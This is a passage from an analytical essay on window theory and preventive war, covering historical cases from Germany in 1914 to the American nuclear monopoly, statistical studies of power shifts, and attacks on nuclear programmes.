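German generals may also have exaggerated what a faster Russian army could do. Russia invaded East Prussia in mid-August 1914, long before its mobilisation was complete, and the small German eastern force destroyed one of the two invading armies at Tannenberg by the end of the month. One battle can't settle the question, and a larger Russian army in 1917 might have fought better, but Tannenberg suggests that Germany could defend itself in the east against worse odds than its planners wanted.

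The planners' faith in attack enlarged the window. Van Evera (1984) quotes Moltke's endorsement of "the principle that the offensive is the best defense". If Germany had planned to hold its western border and send more troops east, it would not have depended on beating France before Russia was ready, and the new railways would have threatened it less. Snyder thinks each continental power would have done better to stay on the defensive. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera uses the outbreak of the First World War mainly to test his claim about easy conquest rather than to test window theory.

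German leaders expected Russia to grow stronger, but Schuker points out that they had no intelligence showing it would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army and railways. He refuses to call the war preventive because he thinks a vague threat at some indefinite time does not justify the word. Robert Jervis, the political scientist who edited the forum, finds Germany's fears for its future after Russian rearmament reasonable, even if a better policy might have dealt with them. Window theory concerns only what German leaders feared, but Schuker's point matters for judging their decision. In the example above, a lower chance of war in 1917 would have made holding back the better choice.

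Germany had also helped to create the threat. Its naval challenge had pushed Britain towards France and Russia, and its army law of 1913 prompted the French service law, though the link to Russia's Great Programme is less direct. A government that treats its rivals' response as an unstoppable trend may not consider changing its own behaviour.

### Would war have come without it?

The comparison between December 1912 and July 1914 is the best evidence that the window affected German policy. Both times, Austria-Hungary was in conflict with Serbia, and Moltke wanted war. In 1912 Germany expected to grow stronger for a time by waiting, because it would have a bigger army and a wider canal by the summer of 1914, and it held Austria-Hungary back. By July 1914 Germany had made most of those gains, and the next large changes would favour its opponents. This time it urged Austria-Hungary on. Germany's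 policy hardened near the peak of its power, as window theory predicts.

But the two occasions also differed because the archduke's murder gave Austria-Hungary a much stronger reason to act and gave Germany some hope that other monarchies would sympathise. Germany had not attacked in 1905 either, when Russia was weaker than at any time in the following decade, so an easy military opportunity was not enough on its own to make it attack.

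Even without the forecast of Russian strength, Austria-Hungary would have wanted to punish Serbia, and Germany would have feared losing its only dependable ally. Stevenson considers the arms race and the shifting balance necessary for the war but far from sufficient, and critical to its timing. It is hard to be sure they were necessary, since historians can't rerun events without them. The forecast's clearest effect was to weaken the case for restraint in Berlin. A chancellor who expected Germany to be just as secure in 1917 could have told Vienna to accept a settlement and dealt with the next crisis when it came, but Bethmann Hollweg's generals had told him that Germany would lose the next one.

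## Windows that states left unused

Germany did not go to war in 1905, although it had a better military opportunity then than in 1914. Cases like this matter as much to window theory as the wars do, because a theory about why declining states attack should also explain why others hold back.

Richard Ned Lebow published *Windows of opportunity* in 1984, during an American debate about a "window of vulnerability". Since the late 1970s, critics of arms control had warned that the Soviet Union would soon have enough accurate warheads to destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. They used the term for the years before the United States could protect or replace those missiles, and many of them assumed that Soviet leaders would exploit a temporary advantage simply because they had it. The Soviet Union never attacked. Even if a strike had destroyed every land-based missile,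 the United States could have retaliated from submarines, so the opportunity was much smaller than the warnings implied.

Windows can make war more likely even if most of them pass peacefully. Suppose that rival states go to war in 2 out of 100 periods when the balance of power is stable, and in 10 out of 100 when one of them is declining. Windows would then make war five times as likely, even though states left nine out of ten of them unused.

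Dan Reiter raised a similar objection about preemptive war. He found only three cases among the 67 wars fought since 1815 and concluded that preemptive wars almost never happen. Van Evera replied that hardly any war has a single cause, so a cause can be important even if it is uncommon or not enough to start a war by itself. If the same is true of windows, the unused ones can help show what else a declining state needs before it will fight.

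### Germany in 1905

By the summer of 1905 Japan had beaten Russia's army in Manchuria and destroyed most of the fleet Russia had sent from the Baltic. Strikes and mutinies were spreading in Russia. France could expect little help from its Russian ally, so Germany could have sent nearly its whole army west without worrying about Russian troops arriving by rail in the east.

Germany also had a dispute to fight over. France was extending its control of Morocco, and Kaiser Wilhelm II landed at Tangier in March to support Moroccan independence. German pressure helped bring down the French foreign minister in June, and France then agreed to an international conference. So far, Germany was behaving as the weak form of window theory predicts, by making harder demands while its rivals' alliance was weak. But when the conference met in 1906, Austria-Hungary was the only great power that firmly supported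 Germany. Germany accepted terms that gave France much of what it wanted, although Russia was still in no condition to fight.

At the end of 1905 Wilhelm told his chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, that it was a bad time for war. The army was still re-equipping its artillery, and he wanted to suppress the socialists before going to war. Britain might also have supported France, and the German navy was too small to protect the country's trade. Historians disagree about whether Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the General Staff, urged the government to attack, but he did advise it that Russia could not fight.

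German leaders were also less afraid of the future in 1905 than in 1914. In July 1905 Wilhelm persuaded Tsar Nicholas II to sign a defensive alliance. The tsar's ministers objected and the agreement soon collapsed, but the attempt shows that the German government did not yet think war with Russia was inevitable. In 1914 Moltke did think so, and he wanted to fight even though Germany's chances were worse than in 1905.

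The contrast suggests that expecting a later war mattered more to Germany than its chance of winning an immediate one. This is compatible with window theory, which treats a likely future war as part of the motive for striking first. It also means nobody could have predicted Germany's choices by comparing army sizes.

### Britain, France and German rearmament

When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Treaty of Versailles still limited the German army to 100,000 men, and Britain and France outspent Germany on defence. In March 1935 he announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions. A year later he sent troops into the Rhineland, a region on the French border that Germany had agreed to keep demilitarised. Britain and France had legal grounds to oppose each step, and at least until 1935 they had the military advantage, but they did little more than protest.

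Some leaders considered striking first. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon's long-range planners, includes Polish and French thinking about a preventive war against Hitler among the episodes that people tend to forget. It suggests that they forget because they don't like to picture democracies planning to start wars. If so, historians may underestimate how often governments have been tempted to strike first, and unused windows will be harder to count than wars.

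As early as 1934, a British government committee named Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy" for which Britain should prepare. The political scientists Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argue that British appeasement was mainly a way of buying time. In their account, British leaders believed by the time of the Rhineland crisis that Germany was already ahead, but expected rearmament to restore Britain's position by the end of the decade. French leaders were more alarmed but unwilling to act without Britain.

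This explanation works better for 1936 than for 1933, when Britain and France were still ahead and delay mostly helped Germany. Britain may have been buying time, but Germany gained more from the delay for most of the decade. By Van Evera's figures, Germany spent about 50 percent more on arms than Britain and France combined between March 1933 and March 1939.

Hitler's talk of peace helps explain the earlier restraint. Many people in Britain also thought the restrictions in the Treaty of Versailles were unfair, which made a war to enforce them hard to justify.

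In March 1936 the French army was far larger than the force Hitler had sent into the Rhineland. But its commander, Maurice Gamelin, told ministers that expelling the Germans would require a general mobilisation, and French intelligence counted German paramilitaries as trained soldiers. The government was weeks from an election and did not want to call up the reserves without British support. French leaders seem to have underestimated a real window, whereas Van Evera worries most about leaders who imagine windows that don't exist.

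Window theory can therefore explain the restraint of the 1930s in several ways. Britain expected to recover, France thought it was weaker than it was, and Hitler misled them both. There is evidence for each explanation, but a theory that can explain peace in so many ways is hard to test on a single case.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. During those years it could destroy Soviet cities without risking atomic retaliation, and informed observers knew that this advantage was temporary.

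In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the United States should use the threat of war to stop Stalin from getting the bomb. In *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, a review of George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), Blackwell writes that Russell would have been prepared to carry out the threat. Russell thought a one-sided atomic war would be better than a later war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. After 1949 he favoured accommodation with the communist countries. Quester considers this change logical, because the Soviet Union could now retaliate.

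Russell's argument depends on how much a preventive war would have reduced the later danger. Suppose a preventive war would have killed 5 million people, and a later war between two nuclear powers would have killed 200 million. Attacking would have saved lives on average only if it cut the chance of the later war by more than 2.5 percentage points. A permanent end to Soviet bomb-building might have done that, but a delay of a few years might not. Russell hoped a world government would make the result permanent. Quester thought a preventive war would have fallen well short of a lasting solution.

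Winston Churchill also favoured preventive war while he was out of office. The Office of Net Assessment's report lists people in the United States who occasionally argued for it, including General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project; the mathematician John von Neumann; and the air force generals Curtis LeMay and Lauris Norstad. General Orval Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, argued for it regularly in his lectures and invited speakers who agreed with him.

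It is unclear how much influence these people had. The report finds no serious American consideration of preventive war before 1949. The historian Gentile, by contrast, writes that the idea was widespread and influenced postwar planning, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against an American ideal. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because officers could discuss striking first and plan for an atomic war without the president ever considering whether to start one.

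### Why the monopoly went unused

American leaders may have held back partly because they thought they had more time. Many American scientists overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. A government that expects its monopoly to last until 1955 has little reason to attack in 1948. According to the Office of Net Assessment's report, this is probably not a sufficient explanation, since even a ten-year forecast should have led someone to study the question seriously.

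The American nuclear monopoly also had limited military value. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in 1948. It had demobilised its army much faster than the Soviet Union, whose troops might have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country. The committee's conclusion is strong evidence that the opportunity was limited, but it came too late to explain American restraint in the earlier years.

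The report treats these weaknesses as partly chosen. The United States could have built more bombs, as it did after the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. If its army in Europe was too weak to stop a Soviet advance, the country had even more reason to preserve the nuclear monopoly that made up for that weakness. But this objection assumes that the government was already looking for a way to use its lead, since a government that had never considered preventive war would not have built its forces for one.

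American leaders may also have thought they could live with a nuclear-armed Stalin. The diplomat George Kennan argued that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler, which made a later war seem less likely. Stalin's behaviour gave mixed evidence for Kennan's view. He showed little outward fear of the bomb while telling his scientists and spies to spare no effort to get one, as the leader of a rising state with something to hide might. But he also blockaded Berlin while only the United States had the bomb, although a cautious rising state would have avoided giving any excuse for a war.

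Quester and the report both attach most importance to morality, arguing that the United States, as a liberal democracy, could not have begun a war of mass destruction in cold blood. They may be right, but the claim is hard to test because almost every other consideration also favoured restraint. It would be more convincing if American leaders had refused to start a preventive war that they expected to be quick and decisive, with few losses.

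### The American lead of the early 1950s

The Soviet test ended the monopoly, but the United States still had far more bombs and better ways to deliver them. In April 1950 the State Department official Paul Nitze and his colleagues drafted NSC-68, a secret strategy paper that called for a vast military build-up. The Korean War, which began two months later, helped persuade the government to pay for it. Defence spending rose from $13.1 billion (4.6 per cent of national output) in 1950 to $22.5 billion in 1951, $44 billion in 1952 and $46.6 billion (12.8 per cent) in 1954.

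A few officials openly called for war. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews advocated fighting to compel peace in a speech that the government disowned. The air force suspended Anderson soon afterwards. NSC-68 rejected preventive war, but according to Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, its aim was "rollback", or becoming strong enough to push Soviet power back without firing a shot. Nitze accepted that this would increase the risk of a general war.

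Van Evera's account of these years relies on Trachtenberg's earlier study, *A "Wasting Asset"*, which traces how American officials adapted their policies to the military balance they expected. In November 1950 General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought the United States might lose a global war. By 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, was describing America as much stronger than the Soviet Union. American policy changed in several places over the same period.

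| Place | Policy in 1950–51 | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | No armed attempt to reopen the access routes if the Soviets cut them, and no general war to defend the city | From 1952, plans to force the routes open, and to begin a general war if the Soviets attacked the city |
| Korea | Restraint, to avoid a wider war | Fewer restraints from August 1951 |
| Indochina | Military leaders opposed fighting China if it intervened | From 1952, plans to fight there and attack the Chinese mainland |

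Some officials cited the shift in power to justify these policies. In February 1951 Secretary of State Dean Acheson opposed a general advance into North Korea because the United States was not yet ready to risk a general war. In June 1954 the Joint Chiefs wanted to press American demands on the Soviet Union while the United States still had atomic superiority. In 1950 people outside the government tended to think America was already strong, and they favoured tougher policies than most officials did.

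In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, Eisenhower raised the question of preventive war with Dulles. He worried about the endless cost of deterrence and wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to "initiate war at the most propitious moment we could designate". He did not pursue the idea. That autumn he asked officials to remove a ban on aggressive action against Soviet-bloc territory from a draft policy paper, but he agreed to give up rollback. In January 1955 he approved another paper that rejected preventive war outright.

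In work discussed in a roundtable on the online forum H-Diplo/ISSF, Trachtenberg has also argued that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars thought. Eisenhower's question supports him, since it shows that even a cautious president could see the attraction of fighting before the Soviet Union caught up.

Van Evera gives several reasons why the United States did not attack. American leaders expected a preventive war to be very costly and thought their allies would disapprove. Soviet policy softened after Stalin died in March 1953, which made a later war seem less certain. The United States also expected its superiority to give way to parity rather than inferiority, so he thinks it had little reason to fear for its independence.

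### Does tougher policy rescue the theory?

The most important evidence for Van Evera's reading is that policy became tougher as American strength grew. But, as with Hitler, this is evidence for windows only if leaders took more risks because their advantage was temporary. The Joint Chiefs did reason this way in their advice of June 1954. So did a presidential study group in 1953, which warned that "time has been working against us" and so argued for an aggressive policy despite a substantial risk of war. But Eisenhower's government did not adopt the policy either group wanted.

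The timing is also a problem for the window theory. The United States began to relax its restraints in Korea in August 1951, but Trachtenberg argues that the rearmament decisions of late 1950 took two full years to transform the military balance. By then Truman was about to leave office. Eisenhower inherited the lead, cut military spending, and by the end of 1954 had settled for an essentially defensive strategy. Acheson complained that the new government was weak. Nitze had already warned that the United States was becoming "a sort of hedge-hog", unattractive to attack but not very worrying to its rivals. If fear of losing the lead had driven policy, the government should have pushed hardest in these years.

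Trachtenberg concludes that in practice the United States never tried to do more than defend the existing division of the world. The plans in the table don't contradict this, because they mostly concerned how to respond if the other side moved first. The United States became readier to risk a general war over Berlin, but it did not use its lead to force the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe.

Van Evera also points out that Soviet policy became more cautious from 1952, as American strength grew. This fits the idea that governments adjust to the balance of power, but it is weak evidence for the window theory. The Soviet Union endorsed North Korea's attack before the main American rearmament began, so fear of that rearmament is unlikely to have caused it.

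The claim that the United States faced only parity is the least convincing part of the explanation. Thermonuclear parity meant that the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, whereas parity in tanks may leave both countries safe behind their borders. The United States had been almost impossible to attack and was about to become exposed to catastrophe, which is a large window of vulnerability in any ordinary sense of the term. American leaders could still accept waiting for parity if they expected the fear of retaliation to restrain the Soviet Union too. In that case, this expectation, rather than the small size of the decline, weakened the motive for war.

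The strong form of window theory therefore fails in the American case, and Van Evera's reply only partly saves the weak form. His reply shows that officials paid close attention to the coming balance of power and that the United States accepted greater risks in defending what it held, but it does not show that the prospect of losing the lead made American policy more aggressive overall.

Advocates of the strong form can answer that these states lacked other conditions for preventive war. In 1905 Germany did not see war with Russia as inevitable. In 1936 Britain expected to recover, and in 1953 the United States thought it could deter a stronger Soviet Union. Levy had already listed the likelihood of a later war as a relevant condition in 1987, and the importance of an expected recovery follows from the theory's logic, so these answers are not merely ad hoc. But they greatly narrow the strong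 form, to the claim that a state is likely to attack only if it expects a deep decline that it cannot reverse, thinks a later war or intolerable coercion is likely, and would rather accept the losses of fighting now. Japan came close to meeting all of these conditions in 1941, but the United States did not in 1953.

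## What the statistical studies find

Individual cases cannot settle how often windows lead to war. Advocates of window theory can cite Japan in 1941 and sceptics can cite the United States in 1953, but historians mostly study windows that were followed by a war or a famous crisis. To find the rate, a researcher also has to count the windows that passed peacefully, and then compare all the windows with periods when neither state was declining.

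Wars are much easier to count than windows. The Correlates of War Project lists the wars between states since 1816 that killed at least a thousand people in battle, but there is no such list of windows. A researcher has to decide how far and how fast power must shift to count as a window, and this decision can reverse the result.

Suppose a researcher divides the history of several pairs of rivals into 1,000 periods, in which 60 wars began. Under a strict definition, 40 of the periods are windows, and 20 of the wars began in them. Under a loose definition, 400 periods are windows, but no wars began in the 360 extra ones, so the windows still contain only those 20 wars.

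| | Strict definition | Loose definition |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 40 | 400 |
| Wars that began in a window | 20 | 20 |
| Share of windows with a war | 50% | 5% |
| Periods without a window | 960 | 600 |
| Wars that began in those periods | 40 | 40 |
| Share of those periods with a war | 4.2% | 6.7% |

War is twelve times as likely inside a window as outside one under the strict definition, but a quarter less likely under the loose definition. In practice, a looser definition would probably also place some of the other 40 wars inside windows, which would bring the two results closer together. But a historian who read the documents on the 20 wars would find the same fears of decline whichever definition was used.

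### When one power overtakes another

Organski and Kugler's *The War Ledger* was an early attempt to count cases of peace as well as war. It compared the strongest powers in pairs between 1860 and 1975, over periods of about twenty years, and measured power by national output. In ten cases the two powers were unequal, or were roughly equal with neither overtaking the other, and no war broke out. In another ten cases one power was overtaking the other, and five of these ended in war.

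The contrast is striking, but the study covered only four wars, so the five cases of overtaking that led to war must count at least one war more than once. Even if all ten cases of overtaking were independent, five wars would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent. Overtaking is also different from a window, because a state can fear decline long before its rival draws level, or when its rival will never do so.

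Kim and Morrow argue in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992) that the moment when a rising state overtakes its rival has no special importance. A predictable rise should have the same effect on a state's demands whether it takes the state to 70, 100 or 130 per cent of its rival's strength. In their model, a rising state is more willing to fight if it is dissatisfied, tolerates risk and expects the war to do it little harm.

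One set of statistical tests, on great-power rivalries of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, showed that a measure of a state's strength has to include the help it can expect from allies. Declining states look for allies, so a rising state may not overtake a declining one until years after its own national strength is greater. Levy notes that in 1914 German generals expected to be able to beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared facing Russia and France together by 1917, so a study that compared only Germany and Russia would miss this window.

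Kim and Morrow also doubt that shifts in power directly cause the largest wars, because governments that foresaw a long and bloody war would avoid it. A shift may lead to a small war that grows when other powers join, as the fighting between Austria-Hungary and Serbia did in 1914. If so, a count of great wars that followed power shifts mixes the effect of the shift with that of whatever drew the other states in.

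The weak point of such tests is that researchers can't observe a government's dissatisfaction or its taste for risk. J. Patrick Rhamey, who defends power transition research, conceded in an *H-Diplo* roundtable (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) that the field had not fully solved the problem of measuring dissatisfaction.

*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) finds no consensus on whether equal or unequal power between states is more likely to lead to military disputes. It attributes this to studies that ignore the "loss-of-strength gradient", the tendency of a state's power to weaken with distance from home.

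### Tests of the preventive motive

When Lemke wrote *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003), nobody had published a general statistical study of how common the preventive motive was or whether it led to war. He wrote a rule for recognising the motive in data on pairs of states, including major powers between 1816 and 1992. The motive was often present when states went to war, but it had no consistent effect on the probability of war. It must therefore have been common in peacetime too, much as in the loose column of the table above.

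This result counts against the strong form of window theory only to the extent that the rule correctly identified the states whose leaders feared decline. Levy prefers separate measures of military, economic and demographic strength to a single index of power, because governments worry about different things. In the mid-1930s, France most feared the growth of the German army, while Britain most feared the German air force.

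Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tried to measure expectations by building a statistical model to forecast each state's future power. They then tested whether the forecasts helped to predict wars. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war went up, other states became more likely to start a war against it.

Of the large studies, this one comes closest to testing window theory, because it uses forecasts and predicts which side will attack. But the forecasts came from a model, and the leaders of the time may have expected something else.

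The test also depends on knowing who started each war. Levy points out that a government with a preventive motive may prefer to provoke its rival into striking first, so that the rival takes the blame. A dataset could then record the declining state as the victim.

*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (Krainin, Ramsay and colleagues, 2022) examines when a rising state can afford to buy peace. In Fearon's model, a rising state can offer at most the whole prize in the first period. The newer study adds a bond market, so that states can borrow. Suppose a rising state expects to have 110 to spend next year and its rival wants 95 now. At 10 per cent interest, the rising state can borrow 100 against next year's money and pay its rival. At 25 per cent, it can borrow only 88, and the bargain fails.

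Krainin and colleagues extended Lemke's study of major powers and found that war was more likely when interest on government debt was higher. This fits their model, but lenders also charge more when they expect a war, so high interest could partly be a result of the danger.

The model in *Preventive war and sovereign debt* implies that the most dangerous shifts in power are extreme but unlikely ones. This makes statistical work harder, because most of these shifts never happen, and a researcher who looks only at how power actually changed will miss them.

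A textbook exercise shows how little a simple measure of power shifts can explain. Williams, in *Commitment Problems*, used pairs of states from 1816 to 2010 that had a realistic chance of fighting, either because they were close together or because one was a major power. He measured their strength with the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending. If A and B are the two states' scores, the shift over the coming year is 1 − k, where

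k = (A this year × B next year) / (A next year × B this year)

If k is above 1, its inverse is used instead, so the measure runs from 0 for no shift towards 1 for an enormous one. A military dispute was more likely in the year before a larger shift, and the result was statistically significant. But Williams judged the practical difference negligible because most shifts are small. The average shift was 0.08 and the median was 0.05.

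A one-year measure is badly suited to detecting windows. For State A and State B, the neighbours whose armies grew by 2 and 10 per cent a year, the shift is 1 − 1.02/1.10, or about 0.07. A shift of that size looks ordinary in these data, yet State B catches up within four years. The measure also ignores which state is rising. Because states build up their forces after a dispute begins, the shift may be a result of the dispute rather than its cause.

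Lemke's result and Bell and Johnson's support different conclusions. Bell and Johnson's deserves somewhat more weight as a test of window theory because the theory is about what leaders expect. Their result shows that expected decline is associated with a higher risk of attack, but not that declining states usually attack.

### Allison's twelve wars in sixteen cases

The most widely quoted figure on power shifts comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, who uses "Thucydides's Trap" to mean the danger created when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 such rivalries over the past 500 years, 12 of which ended in war.

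Allison's team searched general histories for cases of competition between a major rising power and a major ruling one, then followed the leading accounts of each case. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the usual worries about selection bias should not apply because the team looked for every case since 1500 rather than a sample.

This defence works only if the list is complete. Historians are probably more likely to describe a state's rise as a challenge to the ruling power if the two later fought, so peaceful cases may be missing from the list. The Belfer Center was looking for more cases, including regional rivalries and contests between lesser powers. If it found 20 more, all peaceful, the share ending in war would fall from three-quarters to one-third.

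The Belfer Center also acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of national power, so the choice of cases relies on historians' judgements of which states were rising and which were ruling. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, objects to the unclear definitions, the neglect of other causes of war and the selection of cases. He notes that Allison himself accepts that the work might not withstand statistical scrutiny. Even if the 16 cases were a fair and independent sample, the true rate of war could plausibly be between about 48 and 93 per cent.

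People often use the figure to estimate the chance of war between the United States and China. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap* warns against applying a general rate to a single rivalry, and adds that most of Allison's cases were much smaller in scale. It considers only the two world wars and the Cold War comparable, and three cases are too few to give a useful rate.

Steve Chan's book, which Levy called the most thorough critique of Allison to date, questions both Allison's work and power transition theory. According to the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, Chan finds it arbitrary to divide states into "status quo" powers, which accept the existing order, and "revisionist" powers, which want to change it. He also fears that leaders who hear that power shifts are dangerous may act in ways that make them so.

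The figure of 12 in 16 is also limited as a test of window theory because it doesn't separate wars begun by a worried declining state from wars begun by a confident rising state. Only 6 of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet the project's criteria.

### Counts of preemptive and preventive wars

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter identified three preemptive wars among the 67 since 1815: the First World War, China's attack in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack in 1967. People sometimes take this count as evidence against the window theory.

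Van Evera replies that a cause can matter without being enough to start a war by itself, and so he links seven wars since 1740 to the dangers of first-move advantages. They include Reiter's three, the Arab-Israeli wars of 1956 and 1973, and Hitler's attack on Norway in 1940. He agrees that two states rarely come to fear surprise attacks from each other. In his view, the advantage of moving first does much of its harm by making governments hide their strength and their grievances, which would not show up in a count of preemptive attacks.

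Neither list measures preventive war. Reiter's rule would put a purely preventive war among the other 64, so his figure can't show whether preventive war is common or never happens.

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, counted both types together. For the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, he used existing data on which states were revisionist and which state started each war. He counted a war as preemptive or preventive if a status quo state attacked a revisionist one, reasoning that a state content with its position would attack only if it felt threatened. Between 19 and 33 per cent of the wars qualified, depending on the exact rule. His best estimate was 29 per cent, or about 23 wars.

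Subtracting Reiter's 4 per cent from Lindley's 29 does not give the share of preventive wars, because the two men used different rules. Lindley had no data on how close a threat was, so he could not separate preventive wars from preemptive ones. His rule also puts each attacker in only one category. Japan in 1941 both wanted an empire and feared decline, and if the rule classes it as revisionist, its war is left out of the count. Chan's objection to these labels also applies here.

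The states that started the wars Lindley counted together had less than half the power of their targets. He interprets this as a sign of desperation. The finding fits poorly with Copeland's argument that a declining state is most likely to attack while it is still strong, and it suggests that many of these wars may have had little to do with a great power losing its lead.

Lindley also found that the share of wars that were preemptive or preventive grew from 15–18 per cent before 1900 to 30–39 per cent after 1945. The share could have grown either because states became quicker to strike early or because wars of conquest became less common.

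### Windows that the data miss

Some of the shifts in power that most alarmed governments hardly appear in the standard data. Levy's examples are Russia's railways before 1904 and 1914, the Czech arms sale to Egypt in 1955, and Iraq's nuclear programme. Each was expected to bring a sudden jump in strength, but he thinks the Correlates of War figures capture none of them adequately. A railway, for instance, can halve the time an army needs to reach the border without changing the army's size.

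Van Evera makes a related argument about what to measure. He thinks the overall distribution of power explains little about war, and particular kinds of power, such as the ability to attack or to survive a first strike, explain much more. If leaders often imagine windows, as he believes, even perfect data on capabilities would miss many of the windows that mattered.

Other windows are missing because states prevented them. If Debs and Monteiro are right that a government will not start a visible build-up when it expects its rival to attack, the most dangerous shifts never enter the data. The shifts that remain are more often ones a rival could tolerate or failed to notice. Monteiro and Debs add that large and rapid economic shifts are extremely rare. Statistical results are therefore based mostly on small shifts and may not apply to very large ones. Studies of nuclear programmes partly avoid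 this problem, because a programme can leave evidence before the balance of power changes.

A declining state may also get what it wants without a war. Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025), in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, describe a "grand bargain", in which the declining state's threat of war leads to a settlement that stops power from shifting. War would also stop the shift, so declining states turn to war or a grand bargain under the same conditions. Frendem and colleagues apply the idea to the end of the Great Game, the rivalry between Britain and Russia in Asia, which ended peacefully although British leaders had seriously considered war. In a dataset, this case would appear as a window with no effect, even if fear of decline had led to the threat that produced the settlement.

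The effect of windows is harder to see when only some states have a reason to fight. Suppose that decline raises the yearly risk of war from 1 to 3 per cent between states with a serious dispute, and makes no difference between other states. If only a tenth of pairs have such a dispute, the average increase across all pairs is 0.2 percentage points. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that windows hardly matter, even though they triple the risk between states with a serious dispute.

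### How often windows lead to war

Nobody can reliably say what percentage of windows lead to war, because there is no agreed list of windows. The highest rates, a half for Organski and Kugler and three-quarters for Allison, come from small sets of contests between leading powers, and both sets include the two world wars, so they are poor guides to what a declining state will usually do. Most shifts in power between potential enemies pass without a war, and Lemke's results suggest this holds even when a preventive motive is present.

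It is less certain how much a window raises the risk of war. Bell and Johnson's results support an increase, and measurement problems could hide a larger one than most studies find. But those problems are not evidence of a larger effect, which an advocate of the strong form still needs. There are too few past cases of windows as large and sudden as the one Japan saw in 1941 to calculate how often they lead to war.

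## Attacks on nuclear programmes

A nuclear weapons programme opens an unusually well-defined window. A rival knows which state is about to grow stronger and roughly when, because the programme depends on a few reactors or enrichment plants. The rival can also try to prevent the shift by bombing those sites, without defeating the whole country. If fear of decline leads states to attack, nuclear programmes should provide clear examples.

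### How often states attack

Governments have considered such attacks more often than they have made them. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that a state targeted the nuclear facilities or materials of a country without nuclear weapons. Most were part of wars that had begun for other reasons. Britain and its allies repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. These wartime attacks show that a state will hit its enemy's nuclear plants once they are at war, but they do not show that the plants can cause a war.

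Fuhrmann describes only two raids as "bolt from the blue" attacks, Israel's on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. He also describes at least six pairs of states in which one seriously considered attacking the other but held back. In 1967 Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear facility, at Dimona. The Soviet Union asked the United States in the 1970s to help it attack a South African plant. In the 1980s the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute.

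Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tested what led states to attack nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. Their data include attacks that governments seriously considered but did not make, so they cover some of the unused windows that surveys of wars leave out. They count an attack as seriously considered if, for example, a leader authorised it, asked another country to join it, or argued for it in private. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged from the target's.

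Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's test in 2020 with the original data and code, and got the same result for past fighting. The estimate was 2.84 with a standard error of 1.01, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 4.8. The test therefore provides good evidence that past fighting matters, but much weaker evidence about the size of its effect.

The effect of autocracy is harder to interpret. According to Fuhrmann, every non-nuclear state that was attacked was undemocratic. But democracies that built the bomb, such as Britain and France, were allies of the United States, the country best able to stop them. Israel also did not attack autocratic Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war with each other.

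In a 2009 version of their study, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. Fuhrmann nevertheless writes in his chapter that the expected military costs helped stop the United States from attacking China and North Korea, and that India feared condemnation if it bombed Kahuta. These findings may be compatible, because a study that groups attacks governments only considered with those they carried out can easily miss a fear that stops a government from going ahead with an attack it has considered.

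### Waiting until the bomb is close

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model when a rival will attack a nuclear weapons programme. The programme has to complete two stages, and the rival only sometimes learns how far it has got. An early attack would give up years of peace to stop a programme that might have made no progress, so the rival waits. It attacks at once if it learns that the programme has reached the second stage, but can safely wait longer if it learns that the programme is still in the first.

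A rival that hears nothing becomes more suspicious. Suppose the programme has a 20 per cent chance each year of completing the first stage. Starting in the year it does so, it has a 10 per cent chance each year of producing a bomb. The rival would know about a finished bomb immediately.

| Years without news | Chance that the programme is in the second stage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 3 | 43% |
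| 4 | 52% |
| 5 | 59% |

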